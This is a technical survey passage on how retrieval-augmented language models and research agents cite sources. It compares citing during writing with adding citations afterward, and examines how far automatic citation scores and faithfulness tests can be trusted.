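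RetroLLM's ablations also measure only correct answers, and *RetroLLM* leaves answers with citations to future work, but the ablations are still relevant to the question of exact copying. The full system correctly answered 66.0% of questions of the kinds it was trained on. When the model could write any text as "evidence", including made-up text, accuracy fell to 41.6%. With exact copying but none of the measures against false pruning, it fell to 27.2%. Forcing the model to quote real but irrelevant text therefore reduced accuracy more than letting it make up the evidence.

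Asai and colleagues scored citations, but their setup didn't test new searches. On ASQA, every system received the same five passages, and Self-RAG was set to retrieve for every sentence. The 7-billion-parameter version had a support score of 67.8, compared with 7.5 for a Llama 2 model trained on the same questions and answers without passages or special tokens. That gain can't come from better timing or better queries. The researchers also left ASQA out of the ablations that changed when the model searched.

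None of these experiments shows whether searching again reduces unsupported statements. The closest test is in ALCE, where Gao and colleagues let ChatGPT search while writing its answer. After each search, the program showed ChatGPT the best passage and removed it after the model's next action. On all three question sets, the support score was lower than when ChatGPT was given five passages at the start.

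| Support score | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages at the start | 73.6 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Searches during the answer | 58.3 | 45.6 | 14.9 |

This isn't a fair test of searching again, because the model could search only the 100 passages that the original question had returned. It couldn't have found a page about Mack Rides if the first search had missed it. It also had one passage at a time instead of five. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model had trouble writing detailed search queries before it had any passages. The result dates from 2023, and a current model trained to search might do much better.

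It does show that limiting the model to one passage isn't enough to raise support. The program removed the passage after one sentence, so the model had no source text in its context if it wrote a second sentence without searching again.

Repeated searching also takes longer. In tests with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *RetroLLM* reports an average of 0.6 seconds per question for searching once and then answering, 0.8 seconds for the RetroLLM method and 1.8 seconds for IRCoT.

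### How research agents keep their evidence

Research agents extend repeated search to long reports. In these programs, one or more language models run many searches, take notes and write the report with citations. Because the sources are too long to fit in one prompt, the models pass condensed versions to each other.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced this process in MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, which in May 2026 were the top three open systems on the leaderboard of *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks. In a typical system, a searcher first condenses web pages into summaries or copies out snippets. A researcher then turns these into notes with citations. Finally, an orchestrator, the model that manages the others, assembles the report. In MS-Agent, a separate reporter writes the chapters.

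The researchers sampled sentences from each stage and compared them with the text that stage had received. A sentence failed if it contained something that wasn't in that text, relied on uncited material, had no citation or left out a citation it needed. Suppose the notes give the bridge's opening date from passage A and the date the arch met from passage B. A sentence in the report that gives the 19 months between them but cites only A would fail for leaving out B, even though its claim is correct. Exact snippets only had to make sense and be accurate without the surrounding text.

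| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarizing search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Managing and assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Stages that worked on one document at a time made few mistakes, but AI-Q's summaries, which combine all the documents from a search, failed 62.0% of the time. The choice of model matters too, since TrajectoryKit uses a fairly small one at every stage. The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences, so small differences between stages mean little.

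Some faulty notes don't reach the reader. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were inventions. The rest were citation mistakes in sentences that its notes supported, and more searching wouldn't fix those.

The researchers then gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher agent's notes and told it not to use uncited information. These changes raised the support score by 5% and citation precision by 3 to 7 percentage points without lowering report quality. This suggests that agents should keep the original wording of their sources until the final draft, as ReClaim does, though the gains were modest.

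### How often agents' citations hold up

Tests of finished reports give very different results. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy on *DeepResearch Bench* ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. They also cite DRACO, a 2026 test based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. For the leading commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested, support ranged from 39% to 77%.

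Part of the difference comes from what each test counts. *DeepResearch Bench* calculates citation accuracy for each task as:

citation accuracy = statement–address pairs in which the page supports the statement ÷ all statement–address pairs

Statements without a web address don't count toward citation accuracy. If a report makes 40 factual statements, gives one source each for 20 of them, and 18 of those sources support their statements, its citation accuracy is 90%, but its support score is only 45%. Onweller and colleagues' test is much stricter because it also counts uncited sentences that come before a citation.

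Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure missing citations more directly with citation thoroughness, which divides the number of accurate citations in an answer by the number it could have included, given which sources support which statements. In their example, the listed sources could support ten accurate citations, but the answer includes only four, so its thoroughness is 40%. An agent that found good evidence but lost track of it would score badly.

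Some models also fail to produce a cited report at all. Onweller and colleagues report that fewer than half of the open models could do the task, and those that could had success rates of 17–40%, compared with 83–100% for the leading commercial models.

### Finding the evidence or using it

Searching again can reduce unsupported statements only if missing evidence causes them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) tests how much of the difficulty lies in finding evidence and how much in using it. The main test uses questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles, and the researchers marked the lines that contain those facts.

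A single search usually found some of the evidence but rarely all of it. The ten best-matching chunks of text contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. For questions that require chaining facts together, they contained every needed fact only 8% of the time.

The researchers then had three models answer 50 of the questions and cite the lines they used. In one condition, the prompt contained all the necessary articles plus 20 irrelevant ones. In the others, it contained only the chunks a search had returned from the full collection.

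| Model | Correct: articles supplied | 10 chunks | 200 chunks | Correct and fully cited: articles supplied | 10 chunks | 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 60% | 76% | 28% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 48% | 74% | 8% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 44% | 66% | 28% | 14% | 20% |

The accuracy results fit the paper's title. Supplying the articles raised accuracy by 26 to 34 percentage points compared with searching for ten chunks. This somewhat overstates the disadvantage of searching, because the search covered all 609 articles, while the other prompt contained only the necessary ones and 20 more. In a smaller test on scientific papers, where both methods used the same 11 papers, supplying the full papers still scored 0.05 to 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1. That test had only 38 answerable questions.

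The citation results don't fit the title nearly as well, because finding the evidence clearly wasn't enough to get it cited. Even with every necessary article in the prompt, the models gave a correct answer and cited all the marked lines at most 28% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on this measure with ten chunks than with the full articles, probably because it had fewer lines to choose from. The scoring is strict, since a model gets no credit for citing most of the marked lines or for citing a different line with the same fact. With only 50 questions, each figure could be off by up to 14 points.

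Models can also answer correctly without all the evidence. The ten chunks contained every marked fact for only 28% of these 50 questions, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, so it got at least 16 right without all the marked facts. It may have used its memory, guessed or found the same information elsewhere in the chunks. A test that checks only whether answers are correct would count these as successes, so the gains from IRCoT and FLARE don't establish that their statements are better supported.

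When Banerjee and colleagues supplied the articles, asking for line numbers along with the answer raised accuracy from 68% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 82% to 86% for GPT-5, but lowered it from 80% to 78% for Gemini 3 Flash. The sample output in the paper's general prompt puts the line numbers before the answer, so the models may have been citing first. The study didn't test the opposite order, so the gains could come from the request for citations alone, as they did with Zeng and colleagues' shopping assistant.

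They also ran only one search per question. IRCoT's results suggest that further searches would find more of the missing facts, which should help most with questions that require linking several facts. But citation scores were low even when all the articles were supplied, which suggests that many answers would still lack complete citations.

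## Adding citations after the answer is finished

When a model has found the evidence but not cited it, a second pass over the finished answer can add the missing citations. Developers can add this step, called post-hoc citation, to almost any chatbot because it doesn't change how the answer is written. Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, has a separate citation agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. Google's Gemini has a "Double-check response" feature that adds sources to an answer, but Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, found that it properly cited only 15% of sentences.

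### The steps

A typical post-hoc system works in four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, often one per sentence.
2. Find candidate sources for each claim, either with a new search or among passages the system already has.
3. Test whether a candidate supports the claim, using an entailment model or a language model.
4. Attach a citation if it does. If no candidate supports the claim, revise it, delete it or mark it as doubtful.

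Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, describe a system of this kind called CEG. It splits the answer into sentences and compares each one with 100-word passages from Wikipedia. A small model turns every text x into a list of numbers e(x), and the program ranks each passage d by how closely its numbers match those of the claim s:

similarity(s, d) = e(s) · e(d) ÷ (‖e(s)‖ × ‖e(d)‖)

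A high score means the two texts are about similar things, not that one supports the other, so CEG has a language model judge each claim against the best matches. If any claims fail, CEG sends them back to the chatbot with the question and the passages for a new answer, then checks that answer too.

Both the search and the test can go wrong. *Citation Failure* (2025) notes that the search model is usually smaller than the language model, which limits how well it can find sources. CEG tests a claim by prompting a model to check it for factual errors "with the help of" the passage. The model could approve a true claim from memory, and CEG would then attach a passage that doesn't support it. On 1,908 sentences from AI-written biographies, CEG's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false sentences) was 77.6%, so a system that relies on such a test will sometimes rewrite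 true claims and keep false ones.

Claims that need several sources, such as the 19-month gap in the bridge example, are even harder to cite, because a program that tests one passage at a time will reject them. A program can test all 31 combinations of five passages, but 20 passages have more than a million combinations.

### What new citations can repair

Adding a citation to a finished answer does not change the claim, so if no combination of the available passages supports the claim, it remains unsupported whatever the system cites.

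Suppose an answer has ten sentences. Five have citations that support them, three are supported only by passages the answer doesn't cite, and two have no support anywhere. Perfect citations would raise the support score from 50% to 80%. Also deleting the two unsupported sentences, or revising them to match a source, would raise it to 100%.

Wrong citations seem to be more common than invented facts. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, had people check answers from four models in a system they were developing at Amazon. Another retrieved document supported 67% to 91% of the facts that the cited documents didn't support. CiteFix replaces each citation with the document most similar to the claim, without changing the text. For one model, invented facts made up 19% of the unsupported facts before the correction and 67% afterwards. If the number of invented facts stayed the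 same, as it should when the text doesn't change, the number of wrongly cited facts fell by almost 90%.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, also changed only the citations. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to read each statement and output the numbers of the passages it should cite. To make the training data, they used an entailment model to test every combination of passages for each statement.

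| Answers written by | Questions | Support: before | Support: after | Precision: before | Precision: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | ASQA | 19.8 | 42.3 | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | ASQA | 63.6 | 68.3 | 49.6 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | ELI5 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 52.6 | 65.2 |

Support more than doubled for Llama 2, which cited badly to begin with. But for all six models that the researchers had fine-tuned to cite, support on ELI5 changed by less than 1.5 points, while precision rose by 11 to 15 points. The second pass removed many unnecessary or wrong citations but left about half the sentences unsupported. Some of those sentences may have had support that the second pass missed. (Citation quality also improved when GPT-3.5 did the scoring in a smaller check.)

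### Revising the claim

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) developed *RARR*, an early system that changes the text as well as adding citations. It takes a finished passage from any language model and uses PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to research and edit the passage.

One of the examples in RARR's prompts is a passage about how breathing switches between the nostrils, which it says happens about every 45 minutes during sleep. RARR works through such a passage as follows:

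1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the passage, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?"
2. The program searches Google for each question, splits the top five pages into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant one.
3. PaLM works out what the passage and the snippet each imply about the question, and whether they agree. Here the snippet gives an average of about two hours.
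4. If they disagree, PaLM changes the passage as little as possible, in this case from "45 minutes" to "2 hours".

The program rejects very large edits and finishes by listing up to five snippets as evidence for the whole passage.

Because simply copying a source would earn a perfect support score, the researchers also measured how much of the original survived. If x is the original, y the revision and Lev(x, y) the number of single-character changes between them:

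preservation = intent × max(1 − Lev(x, y) ÷ length of x, 0)

Intent is 1 if human raters find that the revision fully keeps the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. A 200-character passage with 10 characters changed would score 95% if its purpose stayed the same.

The table compares RARR with EFEC, an older editing model that worked from the same evidence. Support is the percentage of sentences that human raters found fully supported.

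| Text | Support before editing | RARR: support | RARR: preservation | EFEC: support | EFEC: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's factual answers | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 48.3 | 10.4 |
| PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 | 51.7 | 3.8 |
| LaMDA's replies in conversation | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 48.7 | 23.7 |

The scores before editing measure how well the evidence the system found supported the original text. Revision raised them by 7 to 15 points. EFEC's answers had higher support scores, partly because it reduced whole passages to a single sentence, but they contained much less information.

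RARR still left more than half of the sentences without full support. One reason is that it edits a claim only when the evidence contradicts it, and tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had full support, they still preserved 88% of the text.

Revision can also introduce errors. One passage correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page about watching it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the original network to MeTV. In another case, RARR corrected Homer Simpson's finger count from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

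As with FLARE, searching for a claim tends to find pages that repeat its errors. One passage contained the claim that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article with the same claim, while searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure for research reports. An agent searches for separate evidence on each important claim, keeps the claim if the evidence supports it and corrects it if the evidence contradicts it. When the evidence does neither, the agent qualifies or removes the claim, which RARR generally doesn't do.

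A model needs informative evidence to make such repairs. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 cases. It repaired all 33 when it received evidence that ruled them out, and changed none when the reply contained no information. Revising a longer text can also damage parts that were already sound. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that OpenAI's Deep Research lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations when it revised its reports. A system that revises a report should therefore check the new version as well.

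### Mistaking similar wording for support

The cheapest way to match a claim with a source is to count the words they share. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n)

This measure can hardly tell a true claim about the bridge from a false one:

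| Claim | Passage | Shared series | Score | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in March 1932. | A: Jack Lang opened the bridge on 19 March 1932. | the, bridge, March, 1932 | 0.53 | Yes |
| The bridge opened in August 1930. | B: The two halves of the arch met in August 1930. | the, in, August, 1930 | 0.50 | No |

A program that cited every passage scoring above 0.3 would cite both, and the false claim would look as well sourced as the true one.

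Comparing meanings instead of words reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *AGRAME* (Gangi Reddy, Attia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the search model ColBERTv2 scored sentences against a question about how climate change affects marine ecosystems. It gave 23.3 to a sentence stating only that climate change is leading to many changes in marine life. It gave 16.6 to a sentence that described the effects, such as coral bleaching and reefs smothered by sediment, because that sentence shared less of the question's language.

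Missing context can cause the same error. In another example, a claim about a tournament that the golfer Francis Ouimet won in September came from a passage about the U.S. Open. The program searched for only part of the sentence, which left out September, and chose a passage about Ouimet's win at the Massachusetts Amateur instead.

Models that cite as they write make this mistake too. Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5 7B who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

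Their figure of about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions comes from this test. On a set of questions based on other web pages, the citation moved for only 2.9% of claims. The researchers also replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question. Across all models and question sets, the unrelated passage was cited 0.2% of the time without the copied words, but Qwen's rate reached 10.8% on one of the Wikipedia sets when they were included. Almost all of the effect therefore came from the four copied words, which don't form a complete statement.

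Shared wording is a useful clue when one of a few documents is the source. In CiteFix's audit of 50 questions, keyword matching raised the share of correctly cited facts by a relative 12%, compared with 13.7% for the best method and 7% for a language model that chose the source. The chatbot had written its answers from the documents being searched, so a fact often shared words with its true source. Keyword matching is much less safe when no document supports the claim, because it still finds a closest match. An entailment test should reject many of these matches.

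### Citing during or after writing

The simplest way to compare the two approaches is to keep a model's answers and replace its citations. Gangi Reddy and colleagues did this with PropCite, which splits each sentence into smaller claims and cites the passage that best matches each claim. The answers below used five passages per question.

| Answers written by | Support on ASQA: model's citations | PropCite | Support on ELI5: model's citations | PropCite |
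|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 4B | 21.3 | 54.5 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.5 | 74.2 | 49.0 | 51.9 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 70.5 | 71.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

Post-hoc citation did better every time. Its advantage shrank from 33 points on ASQA for the weakest model to 1 point for Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues had trained to evaluate its own sources.

Qian and colleagues got less favorable results when they removed the citations from answers by Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and added new ones wherever the word overlap with a source exceeded 0.3. This helped only when the model was poor at citing. Once a model cited well, the new citations had lower support and precision than its own.

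Their program used the kind of word matching that gives nearly equal scores to the two claims about the bridge. It had no entailment test and used a fixed threshold, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge was difficult to set. Their result therefore shows that a competent model beats crude word matching, but not necessarily other post-hoc methods. PropCite also lacks an entailment test, but its better matching kept it slightly ahead. Both studies suggest that adding citations afterwards helps less as models get better at citing, and both used models much weaker than current ones.

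*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B for nearly all systems. The simple systems retrieve sources and cite them either during or after writing. The advanced system that cites during writing also reasons step by step, and the advanced post-hoc one is CEG. The four datasets are ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) and FEVER (short factual claims to verify).

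| Dataset | Systems | Correctness: during | Correctness: after | Coverage: during | Coverage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Simple | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| ALCE | Advanced | 20.5 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | Simple | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 12.1 | 11.5 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| REASONS | Simple | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| REASONS | Advanced | 27.2 | 25.9 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
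| FEVER | Simple | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| FEVER | Advanced | 93.7 | 76.6 | 27.2 | 74.4 |

Correctness here is about citations, not answers. It combines the share of citations that match the dataset's list of right sources (precision) with the share of listed sources that the system cites (recall):

citation correctness = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Coverage is the share of the right sources that appear in the response. On ALCE, the advanced post-hoc system covered 75% of the right sources, compared with 37% for the advanced system that cited during writing. On FEVER, citations made during writing were more correct (94%) than those added afterward (75% in the paper's text, 76.6% in its table), but they covered 27% of the right sources, compared with 74% for those added afterward.

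The claim that post-hoc citation finds twice as many of the right sources is based on coverage, which is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in almost the same way as recall. Yet the two scores differ widely. The advanced post-hoc system had 74.8% coverage on ALCE but only 31.8% recall, while the advanced system that cited during writing had 27.2% coverage and 88.1% recall on FEVER.

Comparing the simple systems is fairer because the advanced ones differ in more than when they cite. For example, CEG tests each claim against its sources, which could help regardless of when citations are added. Among the simple systems, post-hoc citation had higher coverage on all four datasets but lower correctness on three.

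Two human raters also judged whether the cited sources backed every claim in an answer. They found full support in 78% of answers with post-hoc citations and 69% of those with citations added during writing. These figures are averages over all methods and datasets, including methods without retrieval. Part of the difference could come from the mix of methods, since some ran on only some of the datasets. On FEVER, the post-hoc systems also received a fixed claim, while the others had to write the statement.

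Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval produced the largest gains. On FEVER, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% for systems that cite while writing. Correctness rose with retrieval in seven of the eight comparisons across the datasets. The exception was post-hoc citation on ALCE, where correctness fell from 88.1% to 34.0%. The 88.1% figure is far above every other result on ALCE, so the test conditions may have differed.

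The study didn't test a system that alternates between references and claims. ReClaim, which works this way, appears only in the related work, so the results don't show whether adding citations afterwards works better or worse than alternating.

### Checking before the final draft

*VeriCite*, by several of Qian's coauthors on the earlier study, runs its entailment checks before the final draft. It uses TRUE to remove every statement in the first draft that its citations don't support. To select further evidence, the model judges each passage separately and writes a short answer from each useful one. TRUE checks the statements in these short answers too. The model then combines the statements that pass into one answer, keeping their citations.

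The table shows the effect of removing each part in turn for Llama 3 8B on ASQA. The last column gives the fall in citation F1.

| Version | Answer correctness | Support score | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.6 | 81.1 | 74.6 | 77.7 | – |
| Without the first draft | 39.2 | 76.1 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 4.2 |
| Without evidence selection | 38.6 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 75.4 | 2.3 |
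| Without entailment checks | 41.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 8.8 |

Removing the entailment checks reduced citation F1 almost four times as much as removing evidence selection. The checks had almost no effect on correctness, so the answers lost few correct facts when the checks discarded unsupported statements. One likely reason is that the draft and the selected evidence often contain the same facts, so a fact can stay in the answer even if the checks remove one version of it.

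The support score was still only 81%, even though every statement that reached the final step had passed a check. The final step can introduce new problems because the model rewrites the statements with all the passages in its prompt, and nothing checks the result.

The choice of checker also affects citation quality. On 200 ASQA questions, citation F1 was 80.1 with TRUE, 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1 and 73.0 when Llama 3 8B checked its own statements. TRUE may have an advantage because ALCE uses the same model to score citations, but that can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 also did much better than Llama.

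## How far the scores can be trusted

Xia and colleagues used TRUE both to filter ReClaim's training examples and to score its answers. If TRUE consistently misses a certain kind of error, the filter keeps examples that contain it, the model learns to imitate them, and the scoring counts the resulting answers as successes.

### Training and scoring with the same model

Let s be the real share of supported claims, a the share of supported claims that TRUE accepts, and b the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. Then:

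measured support score = a × s + b × (1 − s)

If 80% of claims are supported (s), and TRUE accepts 90% of the supported claims (a) and 30% of the unsupported ones (b), the measured score is 78%. TRUE may tend to accept plausible additions, such as a large crowd at the opening of the bridge, and the model may learn to make them. If this raises b to 80%, the score rises to 88%, although no more claims are supported than before.

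ALCE's best-of-four test suggests how large this effect can be. TRUE both selected and scored the answers, and human judges found only about half the gain that TRUE measured. The effect on ReClaim should be smaller because its filter applies only to training examples, not to answers at test time.

In ReClaim's ablations, the single fine-tuned model learned from the same filtered examples as the two-model version but scored only about 70%, so the filter can't account for the two-model version's lead of 20 points or more. The highest scores came from a claim writer that had no fine-tuning and only summarized one reference at a time. The overlap matters more when comparing ReClaim with FRONT or ALCE's prompt, neither of which learned from TRUE's decisions.

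Xia and colleagues used a second judge, GPT-4o mini, which rated ReClaim's answers as the most faithful of the systems compared. But it checked the answers against all the retrieved passages, not just the selected references. A claim that took a bridge's opening date from passage A but cited passage B would therefore pass. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and treat the result as supplementary.

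Qian and colleagues ran a more direct check on their citation-correcting model, which was also trained on TRUE's decisions. By TRUE's measure, the corrections raised citation F1 on a set of 400 questions from 36.8 to 60.0 for Llama 2 7B and from 72.9 to 74.9 for Llama 3 8B, neither of which had been fine-tuned. To test whether such gains were real, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the cited passages supported each statement. Its standards were quite different from TRUE's, but both models rated the same answers as having better citations.

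This result shows that training on TRUE's decisions can produce improvements that another judge also detects. It doesn't show that the improvements are as large as TRUE's scores indicate, or that the same holds for ReClaim. Qian and colleagues' model changes only the citations, whereas ReClaim learns to write the claims themselves, so it has more opportunity to learn wording that TRUE wrongly accepts. To check this properly, people or an unrelated model would have to compare each of ReClaim's claims with its selected reference alone, and the paper reports no such comparison.

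### Long citations and missing ones

TRUE's scores can also differ widely from human ratings when a system was not trained on TRUE's decisions. In the question-answering test in Attribute First, TRUE gave ALCE's prompt a support score of 49.8%, and human raters gave it 87.6%. The two scores for Attribute First's own method were much closer, at 89.3% and 94.4%.

One possible reason is that ALCE's citations were about 45 times as long as Attribute First's, and an entailment model may fail to find the relevant sentence in such a long text. Another is that the 26.9% of ALCE's sentences with no citation count as failures in the automatic score but probably not in the human one.

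The published figures give a rough estimate of how much missing citations lower the score. If 49.8% of all sentences passed and only 73.1% had citations, about 68% of the cited sentences passed. The table compares the automatic and human scores both with uncited sentences left out and with them counted as failures.

| Sentences counted | ALCE: automatic | ALCE: human | Attribute First: automatic | Attribute First: human |
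|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sentences only | 68.1 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 94.4 |
| All sentences | 49.8 | 64.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 |

The scores from TRUE and the raters differ by 38 points. Leaving uncited sentences out of both scores narrows the gap by 18 points, and counting them as failures in both narrows it by 24. Missing citations therefore account for roughly half to three-fifths of the gap.

That leaves 14 to 20 points of disagreement. TRUE was also about 5 points stricter than the raters on Attribute First's short citations, so document length might explain the other 9 to 14 points. These are estimates from averages over 45 questions, and the difference could have other causes.

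Two further results from Slobodkin and colleagues suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. In summarization, ALCE's citations averaged 844 tokens, yet TRUE's score of 88.7% was almost the same as the raters' 89.3%. In question answering, a post-hoc system based on RARR produced citations averaging only 149 tokens. It left 9.6% of sentences uncited and scored 50.2%, about the same as ALCE, whose citations there were 14 times as long.

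The human ratings of long citations have their own weaknesses. Raters took an average of 59 seconds to check ALCE's answers, far too little time to read 2,153 tokens. They may have remembered the documents from earlier sentences or searched for matching words, and a word match can make an unsupported claim look supported. Partial support didn't count, so the raters had to notice every missing detail.

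Replacing TRUE with its successor, the entailment model TrueTeacher, didn't help. Slobodkin and colleagues compared both models' rankings with the human ratings, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. TRUE scored 0.52 and TrueTeacher scored 0.51.

How uncited sentences are scored can affect a comparison between passage and sentence citations more than the length of the citations does. In the human ratings, Attribute First leads ALCE by 7 points if only cited sentences count and by 30 points if all sentences do. The first figure measures how often a citation supports its sentence, and the second measures how much of the answer a reader can verify.

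Citation length is probably a smaller problem in the comparison between ReClaim and ALCE's prompt. ALCE's prompt allows at most three 100-word passages per sentence, which together are much shorter than the 844-token citations for which TRUE's scores were similar to human scores. Researchers could remove the difference in length by scoring ReClaim's claims against the full passages that contain its references.

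An answer may include sentences that don't need a citation, such as transitions or common knowledge. Qian and colleagues therefore leave an uncited sentence out of the support score if the retrieved passages don't support it. This keeps harmless transitions from lowering the score, but it also keeps invented claims from lowering it if the model cites nothing for them. The rule made little difference in practice, raising GPT-3.5's support score on ELI5 from 23.3% to 25.0%.

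The researchers' new definition of precision had a much larger effect. Under this definition, a citation gets credit if it helps support a claim, even when the other citations are enough without it. GPT-3.5's precision on ELI5 rose from 24.9% to 47.2%, with no change to its answers.

### Whether the reference shaped the claim

Even a perfect support score would show only that the references support the claims, not that the model based the claims on them. The difference matters little to a reader who only wants to check a claim, but it matters more when sources disagree or when the reader trusts an answer because it supposedly came from a reliable source.

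Wallat and colleagues (2024) propose two tests of whether a citation reflects what the model used. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on another source. If someone adds irrelevant text to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

Abbas and colleagues ran a test of the first kind when they replaced facts in the passages with false ones. Another option is to remove a passage, such as passage A in the bridge example, and measure how much less likely the claim becomes:

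effect of A = log P(claim | all passages) − log P(claim | all passages except A)

A large positive effect shows that A made the claim more likely. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model could have used A at first and then, when A was removed, found the same date in another passage or in its memory. Replacing the date partly avoids this problem, but another passage may still contain the original date.

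### Moving a citation with copied words

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from sources. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers copied a short cited phrase, usually two to four tokens, onto the end of a different document and asked the question again. For example, they might add "Emperor penguin" to a document without adding any facts about penguins.

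Among answers that repeated the original phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Counting all the answers would lower the 12% to about 9%.

The study had no control to show how often the model would have cited those documents without the copied phrase. Khan and Bhuyan added one when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B in 2026. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another claim. Without the copied phrase, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With the phrase, it did so 79–90% of the time, so that high rate is not evidence that the phrase attracted citations. When the researchers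 counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

These tests show that shared wording can determine which passage a model cites, but not that the claim came from memory. In the example about Heath Ledger, the model may have taken the actor's name from the right article both times and chosen the wrong citation only the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the copied words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to use the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

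Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5 7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it in this way. Across four question sets, the agents' rates of unfaithful citation ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower to 4.3 points higher than the original model's. Only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant, and in that case the agent was 3 points worse. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points, but the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training.

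### Tracing the decision to cite

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation. The clearest example is *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), which investigated what inside Llama 3.1 8B determines whether it adds a citation after a short answer.

The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with a similar document about something else. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the supporting document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then compared the model's scores after the answer for an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, and for a full stop, which would end the sentence.

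They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. If D is the bracket's score minus the full stop's, the effect of a patch is:

effect = (D with patch − D with irrelevant document) ÷ (D with supporting document − D with irrelevant document)

Suppose D is 4 with the supporting document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a difference of 6. If copying one component's output from the first run into the second raises D to −0.5, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 6, meaning that component restores 25% of the difference between citing and not citing.

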